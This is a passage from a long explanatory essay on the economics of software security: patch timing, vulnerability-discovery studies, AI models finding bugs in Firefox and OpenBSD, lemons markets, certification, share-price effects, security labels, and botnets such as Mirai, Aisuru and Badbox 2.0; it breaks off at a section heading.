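In all these models, repair after release is affordable, but software engineers have long taught that late repair is very expensive. This belief is based in large part on figures that Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, gathered from TRW, IBM and other firms in the 1970s. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he reported that in large projects, correcting a mistake in the requirements cost about 100 times as much once the system was in use as it did while engineers were still writing the requirements.

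If the requirements for a banking system state that no account can ever be overdrawn, programmers may build that rule into the database, the customer's screen, the monthly statement and the tests. Changing that sentence in the requirements takes minutes, but changing all of those parts later may take months. The ratio between the cost of a late fix and an early one depends on the size of the system. Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the figure of 100 to 1 in 2001 but put the ratio nearer to 5 to 1 for small, less critical systems.

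In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Tim Menzies and three colleagues tested the belief that defects take more effort to resolve the longer they are left, using records of 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence that resolving defects in a later phase took consistently or substantially more effort than resolving them soon after their introduction. They suggested that the effect might be a relic that now appears only in certain kinds of project.

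The study's teams were probably more careful than most, since all of them followed the Team Software Process, in which developers record the minutes they spend on each defect and inspect designs and code before testing. Such teams may catch the most expensive mistakes early. The study also measured only developers' effort, so it could not show what a late defect costs the people who use the program. But Boehm's comparison is flawed too, because bugs that survive until a system is in use are likely to be the hardest to find, and some of their extra cost would have arisen whenever engineers tackled them.

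Boehm's ratio is also the wrong one for a vendor choosing a release date, because it compares the cost of fixing an error in the requirements with the cost of fixing it after release. When it chooses the date, the vendor has already written the program, so it has to compare a repair during final testing with a repair shortly after release. The difference in cost between those is likely to be much smaller than 100 to 1.

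A large vendor may still do better to release early even if a bug costs 100 times as much to fix after launch. If the bug in the earlier example cost $20,000 to fix before launch, the $2 million repair after launch would match that ratio. The vendor would still release early to avoid losing $6 million in sales, and waiting would pay only if the late repair cost about 300 times as much as the early one. The disputed ratio matters more to a smaller vendor that would lose $600,000 by waiting. That vendor should wait if the ratio is 100 to 1 but release if it is 5 to 1, because the late repair would then cost only $100,000.

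Both ratios cover only what the developer spends. In a 2002 study, the research institute RTI estimated that faulty software cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year and that users bore more than half of that. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, customers bear the cost of testing and installing patches, and many leave their systems unpatched as a result. If this work took $5 of staff time for each of 2 million copies, customers would spend $10 million installing a patch that cost the vendor $2 million to produce.

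## What happens between release and repair

A vendor that plans to repair its program after release needs time to do it. If attackers found the worst security holes in the first week, emergencies would soon use up the money the vendor saved by skipping tests. For most of the history of commercial software, vendors have had more than a week.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured how much longer for 38 widely used packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They matched the release dates of 700 versions with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities published between January 1999 and January 2008, and kept only vulnerabilities that someone had shown to be usable in an attack.

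A study of 700 software versions compared the time from each version's release to its first published vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 versions (62 per cent), although an engineer would expect it to be shorter because users report ordinary bugs fastest just after release. The median time to the first published vulnerability was 110 days. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

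Clark and colleagues call this quiet period a honeymoon. The effect is real but moderate. If vulnerabilities were found at a steady random rate, the wait for the first would still be longer than the wait for the second in half of all versions. A new version also starts with few users, so attackers have less reason to study it.

Their explanation is that attackers first have to learn how a program works. In 77 per cent of cases, the first vulnerability published in a new version also existed in an older one. Those vulnerabilities can't have been easy to find, because they had gone unnoticed through at least one earlier release. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in old code. Programmers like to reuse code that has worked for years, but attackers have also had those years to study it. Windows XP had 28 published vulnerabilities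 in its first year and 119 in a year when it was about six years old.

In about a fifth of cases, the vendor released a new version with a hole that was already public, so there was no quiet period. Counting these cases cuts the median quiet period to 83 days.

The dates show when someone published a vulnerability. An attacker may have found it earlier and kept quiet, so users may have been in danger sooner than the figures suggest. But a vendor's reputation suffers only when people learn of a vulnerability, so the publication date may be more useful than the date of discovery for predicting the vendor's behaviour.

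### Whether old code grows safer

Repairing a program over time makes sense only if each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer holes to find. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether it does. Rescorla could not rule out from his data that people keep finding holes in a given piece of software at the same rate for years.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They chose it partly because, if its security had not improved, other software would probably have done no better. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions, to the version that introduced it.

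Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the code when the study period began. Code from before the study also made up 61 per cent of the final version, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the program. Half of the old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

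The expected gap between reports of security holes grew from about 20 days to 42. Ozment and Schechter estimated from this slowdown that people had found about 68 per cent of the original holes, which would put the total near 130 and leave about 40 still in the code.

The number of reported vulnerabilities doesn't measure how hard people are looking for them. A fall in reports may mean that few holes remain or that the searchers have lost interest. The encryption library OpenSSL shows that a low number of reports can be misleading. After the discovery of its Heartbleed flaw in 2014 brought it money and attention, its developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

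Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox from 2011 onwards. They too concluded that both programs grew safer with age, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. So patching seems to improve security slowly in programs that people keep examining, but the process starts again for the code that each new feature adds.

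### One attacker against ten million hours

Anderson's 2001 calculation showed that patching may never catch up with the bugs in a very large program. In his example, a product has a million bugs. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year finds about one of them in that time, and a defender with ten million hours of testing a year has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the same one.

Because of the arithmetic error in his paper, Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. At the hours he stated, Brian would have a little under a 10 per cent chance of finding it in ten years, and would need about 69 years for an even chance.

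To have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug within a year, Brian would need almost 700 million hours of testing, the full-time work of about 350,000 testers.

Anderson suggested removing many bugs at once, as well as keeping the critical part of a system small enough to search. If half of the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a better compiler might eliminate them all, and Paddy would then need twice as long to find his first bug.

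Judging by OpenBSD, a search can succeed when there are far fewer bugs to find than in Anderson's product. If Ozment and Schechter's estimate is right, searchers found about two-thirds of roughly 130 holes in OpenBSD in seven and a half years. Brian would have found about 7 per cent of the bugs in Anderson's product in that time.

### What makes vendors patch sooner

Once someone finds a vulnerability, the vendor decides how quickly to fix it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment after the vulnerability was published. For example, if an unpublished vulnerability had a 1 per cent chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days, and publication would cut it to about 40.

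Publishing a vulnerability also alerts attackers, so a faster patch doesn't prove that users are better off. It does show that vendors could have moved faster. A vendor loses almost nothing by delaying while the vulnerability is secret, but once it is public, customers can see how long the fix is taking.

Competition has a similar effect. Vendors often share a flaw because they use the same component or follow the same standard, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched such flaws faster when more companies were affected. An earlier version of that work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated the size of both effects.

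The risk that another affected vendor would patch first, and so reveal the flaw to everyone, brought patches forward by about 24 days. Pressure from users, who can compare direct rivals and punish the slowest, brought them forward by 52 days on average. Firms with larger sales also patched sooner, by about 2.5 days for each extra 10 per cent of sales, as one would expect when the cost of a patch doesn't depend on the number of copies.

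Competition helps security at this stage, because the same pressure that leads a firm to release early can also lead it to repair quickly. Customers can see a late patch much more easily than a hole nobody has found yet. These results cover only repairs, though, and a firm that patches quickly may have many holes to patch because it skipped the tests.

The result may not hold in every market. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) studied web browsers from 2007 to 2016 and found that their makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, though the effect shrank when one firm became too dominant. Browsers are free and earn their makers money from advertising, so a maker with more users has more to lose from each user who leaves. A few large firms that watch each other closely may be enough to speed up patching.

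### Patches that nobody installed

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious hole in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry began to spread through that hole, locking files and demanding payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that every infected health organisation had left Windows unpatched or was using a version that Microsoft no longer supported.

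Microsoft had done well by the usual measure, releasing the patch two months before the attack, but a patch protects only the computers that have it. Hospitals had reasons to wait, because an update can stop a scanner or a laboratory system from working, and testing it first takes staff and time. Microsoft had ended ordinary support for Windows XP in 2014 and supplied new XP patches only to paying customers. It gave the XP patch to everyone within a day of the outbreak, which suggests that the extra copies cost it little.

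WannaCry also matched a scenario in Anderson's 2001 paper, in which an American intelligence agency discovers a hole in Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency's head would get credit for the spying, while foreign attacks on Americans through the same hole would probably go unnoticed, so Anderson expected agencies to keep quiet. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency had used the hole behind WannaCry for more than five years before unknown people stole its attack tool and published it in April 2017.

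Phone manufacturers often held up repairs. Google writes repairs for Android, its phone operating system, but in the early 2010s each manufacturer had to adapt them to its own models, and mobile networks often tested them again before customers received them. A manufacturer that had already sold the phone earned nothing from this work.

In a 2015 study, Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of Cambridge University used an app installed by about 20,000 volunteers to record which version of Android their phones were running, then compared those versions with 11 known critical vulnerabilities. On average over four years, almost 88 per cent of the phones were vulnerable to at least one. The typical phone received 1.26 updates a year. The researchers also scored manufacturers out of ten on how well they kept phones up to date. Google's Nexus phones scored 5.2, and the average was 2.9.

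The volunteers probably took more interest in updates than most owners, since they chose to install a research app. Some manufacturers have improved since then. Google began promising seven years of updates for its leading new models in 2023, and Samsung did the same in 2024. These promises don't cover phones that were already in use.

### The shrinking interval before an attack

Vendors and customers have less time to act after a security hole becomes public than they used to. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack. It put this at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that on average the attacks began a week before the patch came out.

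In 2025 VulnCheck, a company that catalogues attacks, identified 884 vulnerabilities that showed signs of use by attackers for the first time. Attacks on about 29 per cent of them had started on or before the day the vulnerability entered the public catalogue, up from about 24 per cent in 2024.

Both companies count only vulnerabilities that attackers used. The public catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, so attackers ignored the great majority, at least for a time. The companies also measure time from disclosure or repair, whereas Clark and colleagues measured it from release, so a new version may still have some quiet months. But the recent figures do undermine the assumption that a customer can safely take a month or two to install a patch.

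Note's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* reports that the security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 disclosures of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier.

### Old defects and AI models that find them

AI now finds some of the vulnerabilities that need repair. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high in severity. In April, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 repaired 271 vulnerabilities that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Shi and colleagues' record for Firefox averages about 180 a year. The two counts use different definitions, but 271 is a very large number for one search of a program that people had examined for two decades.

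Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, under which it gave the model to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD was 27 years old, so it dated from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, and all the searches since then had missed it.

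Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders could not check most of the vulnerabilities it counted, because more than 99 per cent were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld their details. But maintainers confirmed and repaired the examples it did publish.

Anderson's example helps show who gains when searching gets faster. Suppose AI multiplies Paddy's and Brian's testing hours by the same factor, and Brian repairs each bug as soon as he finds it.

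| Speed of testing for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2001 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost none |

Faster searching helps attackers at first. It helps defenders only when they can find nearly all the bugs, which is possible because even a million bugs is a finite number. Mozilla's engineers were similarly hopeful after their work on Firefox, concluding that defenders may now be able to find all the defects.

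Brian has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, however, and few defenders have that advantage. Volunteers who maintain an equally large free program and have 10,000 hours a year between them would find only 1 per cent of its bugs, even at the highest speed in the table. They would miss about 990 of the bugs that Paddy found. This is the argument for giving such maintainers early access to the best tools.

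The table also assumes instant repair, which is far from true given the unpatched 99 per cent. People have to check the reports, write safe patches and persuade millions of owners to install them, and a model can produce reports faster than people can do this work.

This changes what a vendor gains by postponing repair. Attackers used to take years, in some cases, to find a hole left by a skipped test, and the vendor could expect to fix many such holes quietly in later versions. If attackers can run a capable model against a program on the day it appears, the vendor can't count on that delay. But the vendor can run the same model before release, which makes testing cheaper. In the earlier example, a firm that planned no patches released after four months with 100 bugs. If its testers halved the remaining bugs every week instead of every month, it would release after six weeks with 25 bugs.

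That helps new programs. For software already in use, the outcome depends on whether the vendor can still update it. A browser that updates itself can receive hundreds of repairs within days. A hospital scanner or an old phone that no longer receives updates keeps all its security holes, and attackers with better tools will find more of them.

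## Buyers who cannot see the risk and victims who never bought the product

A router with a dozen security holes looks and works just like a router with none, so buyers can't tell which one they are buying, like the used-car buyers in George Akerlof's market for lemons.

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer has an even chance of getting a good car, so the price starts at $2,000. Nobody will sell a $3,000 car for that, so only the bad cars stay on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, and people who would pay $3,000 for a good car can't find one.

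Whether the market collapses depends on the share of good cars and the price their owners will accept. If the owners would accept $2,400 and 80 per cent of the cars are good, buyers will offer $2,600, the average value, and the good cars will sell. Good cars leave the market only if their share falls below 70 per cent.

Unlike a used-car seller, a vendor of new products chooses how good to make them. Suppose an ordinary router costs $30 to make and is worth $40 to a buyer, and making it secure costs another $10 and adds $20 to its value. If every maker built secure routers, buyers would pay $60, but any one maker could skip the security, save $10 and still charge $60 because buyers can't see the difference. Once buyers learn to expect insecure routers, they pay only $40, which is what a secure one costs to make. A maker of secure routers then earns nothing, so buyers go without protection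 that is worth $20 to them and would cost $10 to add.

Software vendors, like their buyers, often don't know how secure their products are, so forcing vendors to reveal what they know would achieve little. Anderson and Moore hoped that markets in vulnerabilities would provide a measure of security. If a new hole in one browser costs $50,000 and one in another costs $5,000, the first browser is probably harder to break into. The economist Rainer Böhme proposed trading pairs of contracts, one that pays out if someone finds a hole by a certain date and one that pays out if nobody does. If the first contract pays $100 and trades at $30, traders think there is about a 30 per cent chance that someone will find a hole by that date.

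Companies buy vulnerabilities but keep many of the prices secret. The prices depend on how much attackers want to get into a program as well as how hard that is.

Some buyers could judge quality but have little reason to care. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be poor from well-known suppliers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired if something goes wrong.

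### Certificates that vendors pay for

In the 1980s the US government began testing the security of computer systems it might buy, using standards known as the Orange Book. Anderson thought the scheme's great virtue was that the government both carried out the tests and relied on the results. But according to Anderson and Moore, cautious civil servants took so long that the products they approved were often too old to be useful. Managers who wanted the latest software accepted products whose vendors had only started the process, and many vendors never finished it.

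A European scheme, ITSEC, had vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products, and the Common Criteria, the international standard that followed in the late 1990s, kept this arrangement. This let vendors choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. A laboratory that was too lenient could in theory lose its government licence, but agencies were very reluctant to withdraw one even after a scandal, because they feared undermining confidence in the whole scheme. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

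Vendors also had a large say in what the laboratory tested. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, after an evaluation that assumed its users were not hostile and that any attempts to break in would be casual. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, spread across the internet through a hole in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluation was sound for the threats it considered, but a customer who saw only the certificate would not have known how mild those threats were.

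A security certificate can even hurt the customer. If someone forges your digital signature, you may want a court to make the maker of the signing device hand over its design documents. Anderson warned that a court might refuse if the device had a certificate. He suggested that a cynic could see this as the reason makers of such devices were among the most enthusiastic about the Common Criteria, a standard for certifying security.

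Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3 per cent of websites were malicious, compared with 8 per cent of those certified by one large vendor of seals of approval. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a shop that people already trust. Shoppers who took the seal as a good sign would have been more likely to choose a malicious site than shoppers who ignored it.

The Common Criteria survive, mostly where governments require a certificate. In 2024 the European Union based its first cybersecurity certification scheme on them.

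### How investors react

Shareholders could punish a vendor for insecure software even if customers didn't. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested this in 2007 using 147 announcements of vulnerabilities in the products of listed software companies. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its value on the day of the announcement, after adjusting for the movement of the whole market.

Telang and Wattal found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6 per cent when a vulnerability was announced, or around $860 million per announcement in their sample of mostly very large firms. The usual loss is probably much smaller, which weakens the incentive to write safer code. Windows XP alone had 119 published vulnerabilities in one year, and if each had permanently taken 0.6 per cent off Microsoft's price, the company would have lost half its value that year. Telang and Wattal took their cases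 from newspapers and official security alerts, so they counted vulnerabilities that had made the news. Investors also probably expect regular vulnerabilities from a large vendor and react only when one is worse than usual.

The losses were larger for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when no patch was ready. Vendors therefore have a reason to prepare a patch before a vulnerability is announced, as well as to avoid the vulnerability.

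Most later studies instead measure the share price of a company that attackers have broken into. That company is usually a customer, such as a bank or a retailer, and the software vendor whose program let the attackers in may lose nothing. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), a paper about thefts from cryptocurrency organisations, cites a combined analysis of 63 studies that put the average share-price loss at 0.95 per cent.

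On the LSE Business Review site in 2019, Vernon Richardson, Rod Smith and Marcia Weidenmier Watson reported a smaller loss. They compared 417 American companies that had suffered 827 breaches with similar companies that had suffered none. The average loss was less than 0.3 per cent, and the difference disappeared within days. Later sales, profits and audit fees did not differ either. They found substantial damage only in rare catastrophes. Shares in the credit agency Equifax, for example, fell 18.4 per cent after it reported a breach affecting more than 140 million people in 2017.

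They compare these small losses with a government estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy at least $57 billion in 2016, and conclude that private citizens and the wider economy bear the cost. They quote Jason Spaltro, then head of information security at Sony's film studio, who said, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." That reasoning is sound if the estimate is right and $1 million is the whole loss. In 2014 attackers broke into the studio and published unreleased films and thousands of employees' personal details. Sony expected the investigation and repairs to cost it about $35 million in that financial year alone, not counting the employees' own losses.

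Studies that follow companies for a year find larger falls in share price. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events* cites one that found losses of 15 to 18 per cent, and *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites another that found 3.5 per cent. Estimates can vary this much because a share price can easily move by 20 per cent in a year for reasons unrelated to security, and because the result depends heavily on which companies the researchers choose for comparison.

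Since 2023 American companies have had to report serious security incidents to the financial regulator. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 of these reports from 36 companies and found that share prices fell an average of 3.07 per cent between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 per cent, while shares in larger ones rose 0.43 per cent. Block did not adjust for market-wide movements, and small companies' shares move a lot anyway. But his figures are consistent with Telang and Wattal's finding that size protects a company, and software markets tend to produce large companies.

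### What shoppers say they would pay

Insecure products could also persist because buyers don't value security. To test this, Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020), in *What is security worth to consumers?*, asked 971 people in Britain how much extra they would pay for a more secure version of one internet-connected household device. Each person saw the device's usual price and imagined a version with either 50 or 90 per cent fewer security incidents a year.

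| Device | Usual price | Average extra payment | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £64 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50 | 28% |
| Television | £500 | £69 | 14% |

If shoppers behaved like this, a router maker could charge £65 instead of £40 and would have a strong reason to invest in security. But nobody had to spend any money, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when asked such questions. Answers also varied widely around the averages.

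The size of the improvement made no statistically significant difference to the answers. Someone who has worked out what security is worth to them should pay noticeably more to avoid 90 per cent of incidents than to avoid half. Blythe and colleagues suggested that their sample may have been too small to detect the difference, or that people already thought the risk was low, since nobody had told them how many incidents to expect. The answers may instead mostly express approval of security in general.

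Some participants first ranked 17 pieces of information, such as whether a device updates itself, by how much they wanted to see each one on a label. Those asked about security cameras after this exercise offered £78 on average, while those asked before it offered £53. There was no significant difference for the other devices. Thinking about security for a few minutes may make shoppers value it more, at least in home security cameras.

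In the 2023 study *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues gave 180 people a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants were still willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy in internet of things (IoT) devices, which are everyday objects with an internet connection. They paid the most for having the maker store their data without their identity attached. They cared least about replacing a simple password with a login that needs a second proof of identity, mainly because they found it inconvenient.

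That preference matters because a stolen password can let an attacker take over a device, and anonymous storage does nothing to prevent that. Even well-informed shoppers may pay for protection they can imagine needing and refuse the protection that would do the most to keep attackers out.

### Security labels

Security labels are meant to solve the used-car problem by helping buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with several label designs, in which people again made their choices on a screen. They were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied that the device's security was weak. For two of the designs, they were willing to pay as much for security as for extra functions.

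Singapore has the most developed labelling scheme, which its Cyber Security Agency launched in October 2020. The label shows one to four stars, one for each level. For the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared factory password and receiving software updates. The second also covers how the company developed the product. At the third level, an approved laboratory checks the software, and at the fourth, its staff try to break into the device.

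Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has labelled several hundred products, and Finland, Germany and South Korea recognise its labels in some form. The most certain effect comes from the law, which since April 2021 has required home Wi-Fi routers to meet the first of the scheme's four levels before they can be sold in Singapore. This changes which routers are on the shelves even if shoppers ignore the labels. The two lower levels rely largely on the maker's declaration, while at the upper two the maker pays for the test, as under the Common Criteria. The agency approves each label, so the scheme depends on how well the agency checks.

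The United States has made much less progress. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. The mark combines a shield logo with a code that shoppers can scan for details, such as how long the maker will supply updates. The FCC chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, to run the program, and the White House launched it in January 2025. That June, the FCC's new chairman said the agency was investigating UL's ties to China. UL withdrew in December 2025, before any product had carried the mark.

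A presidential order called for federal agencies, from January 2027, to buy only consumer devices that carry the programme's mark. This might have mattered more than shoppers' choices, because a government that buys in bulk can employ people to read the details behind a label. Few households will read those details for a £40 router.

### When someone else pays

Even a perfect security label shows buyers only the risk to themselves. In Varian's example, computer owners would hardly spend $1 to protect Amazon, and the label gives them no reason to spend more.

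Anderson compared this to a village common where 100 peasants graze their sheep. Suppose another sheep is worth $10 to its owner but eats grass worth 20 cents to each peasant, or $20 in all. The owner gains $9.80 after counting his own lost grass, and the other 99 together lose $19.80. He buys the sheep, and everyone else does the same until the common is bare. This happens even if every peasant knows how his extra sheep affects his neighbours, as long as each considers only his own gain.

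The gap between a buyer's benefit from security and the total benefit can sometimes be measured. Anderson and Moore cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so when enough owners install one, stealing any car in the city becomes riskier. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the device's total benefit. If the same were true of a $50 security product, an owner who valued its protection at $9 wouldn't buy it, even though its total benefit would be more than $90.

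Cash machines show that changing who bears a cost can change behaviour. American banks had to disprove a customer's complaint. In 1980, a New York court believed Dorothy Judd, who said $800 had vanished from her account, over Citibank's computer records.

British customers had a harder time. John Munden, a police constable in Cambridgeshire, complained in 1992 about withdrawals he said he hadn't made. His building society, the Halifax, insisted its system was secure, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal in 1996 after the Halifax refused to let Anderson, the defence's expert, examine its computers.

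The difference in liability also affected how carefully banks looked after their machines. American banks had a reason to find faults because they paid for the resulting thefts, while British banks could leave a fault alone and refuse to refund the customer.

Cash-machine customers had a contract with the bank, so their losses were not strictly externalities. The same is true of many people whose data a company loses. Others have no say in the purchase. Anderson and Moore point out that hospital directors and insurers buy medical record systems mainly for help with accounts and costs, while patients suffer if the records leak.

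### Mirai

In 2016 the Mirai malware infected devices whose buyers had no way to see how weak the security was, and used those devices to attack other people.

Mirai infected internet-connected security cameras, their video recorders, home routers and a few printers. Many ran a service called Telnet, which lets someone give a computer commands remotely. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device running Telnet, then tried to log in with ten name-and-password pairs picked from a list of 62. Most of the passwords on the list were factory defaults that makers used on every unit of a model. If a pair worked, the infected device reported it, and another machine installed Mirai on the new device.

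The best account is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues. (A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one controller.) They monitored about 4.7 million unused internet addresses, which should receive no ordinary traffic. Devices infected with Mirai probed addresses at random, and an oddity in how the program built its messages made these probes easy to recognise.

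Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. For most of the following months it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000. Its creators published its code in September, which allowed other criminals to adapt it to exploit a flaw in certain routers. After they did, it briefly reached 600,000 devices at the end of November.

The controllers ordered the devices to flood targets with traffic. On 20 September they attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who investigates online crime, with traffic peaking at 623 gigabits a second. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, stopped because the attack was affecting its paying customers. In October attackers hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the right computer for each web address, and many people in America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix, Reddit or other popular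 sites for much of a day. In November a version of Mirai tried to infect home routers across Germany and crashed many of them instead, cutting off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

The people who could have prevented the damage bore almost none of its cost. The owners' cameras usually kept working, though perhaps a little slowly. Graduate students at Berkeley estimated in 2018 that the attack on Krebs cost the owners about $324,000 in extra electricity and internet traffic, or $13.50 per device. That estimate assumed owners paid for each unit of data, so a household on a flat-rate connection would have paid much less and probably noticed nothing.

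One of the makers was Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese company that supplied parts for cameras and recorders sold under many other names, so a buyer might never have seen its name on the box. Xiongmai blamed owners for not changing their passwords and announced a recall of some cameras sold in the United States. But according to the security company Flashpoint, owners of many devices with its parts could not change the Telnet password, because Xiongmai had built it into the software. Changing the password on the device's settings page did not change the Telnet password. Flashpoint found more than 500,000 such devices online.

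Dyn had made none of the cameras, but about 8 per cent of the web domains using its service stopped doing so after the attack, according to the security-ratings company BitSight. Krebs was told that comparable protection for his site would cost between $150,000 and $200,000 a year. Google then offered it for free.

If giving each camera its own random password, printed on a sticker, had added 50 cents to its cost, doing so for 600,000 devices would have cost $300,000. That is slightly less than what the Berkeley students estimated the attack on Krebs alone cost the devices' owners. The makers had no reason to spend the money, since buyers couldn't see the improvement and the makers weren't paying for Dyn's lost business. A security label could have solved only the first problem, because a buyer who knew that a cheap camera might one day help knock Netflix offline might well have bought it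 anyway. Outsiders' losses are therefore the harder problem to solve, and several governments have since banned shared factory passwords.

In December 2017, three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. They had started out by attacking servers for the video game *Minecraft*. A court later sentenced them to probation and community service.

### Botnets in 2025 and 2026

Device botnets are now several times larger than Mirai and far more powerful. Aisuru, a botnet that grew out of Mirai's code, infected mainly home routers, cameras and video recorders. In April 2025, according to the Chinese security group XLab, Aisuru's operators broke into a server that the router maker Totolink used to send out software updates, the usual remedy for security flaws, and infected the routers that downloaded them.

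Estimates of Aisuru's size vary widely. XLab counted about 300,000 devices in September 2025, and the internet company Cloudflare estimated between one and four million at the end of the year. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has some incentive to report large numbers, but it also sees much of the traffic.

Kimwolf, a related botnet, mostly infected cheap Android TV streaming boxes. Its operators exploited residential proxy services, which rent out people's home connections so that customers' traffic seems to come from ordinary households. Through a rented connection, they could reach other devices in the same home, including TV boxes whose makers had left a remote-control feature open without a password. The home router normally blocks outside connections, but it couldn't stop an attack from inside the network. The security company Synthient put the number of infected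 devices at more than two million in January 2026.

Cloudflare measured a 35-second attack by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in late 2025 at 31.4 terabits a second, about 50 times the peak of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The number of infected devices grew much less than 50-fold, so much of the increase probably comes from faster home connections, which let each hijacked device send more traffic.

Badbox 2.0 was larger still. Google sued its operators in July 2025 and said the botnet had infected more than ten million devices running Android without Google's certification, many of them television boxes. Some arrived with malware already installed, and others were infected when their owners downloaded apps during setup. Criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and rented out the owners' internet connections. The owners could not have prevented this by choosing a better password, and when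 they bought the devices, they could judge only the low price.

In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities seized infrastructure that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Seizing the infrastructure stops the attacks for a time but doesn't repair the devices, so another group can infect them again.

Internet providers have started to suffer too. Netscout, which helps them manage traffic, reported in 2025 that attacks from infected devices in customers' homes had been heavy enough to slow other customers' connections and make some of the providers' equipment fail. Providers now pay part of the cost that Varian wanted network operators to bear, even though the law hasn't changed. This gives them a reason to find and disconnect infected devices, but the companies that made the devices still pay almost nothing.

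## How Microsoft's incentives changed, and changed again

Microsoft is a useful test of whether incentives explain security, because its incentives have changed at least twice in 25 years. In 2001 Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and when a worm shut down an office network, the staff knew whose software had let it in. By contrast, few buyers knew who had made the cameras that Mirai hijacked.

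### Four worms in two years

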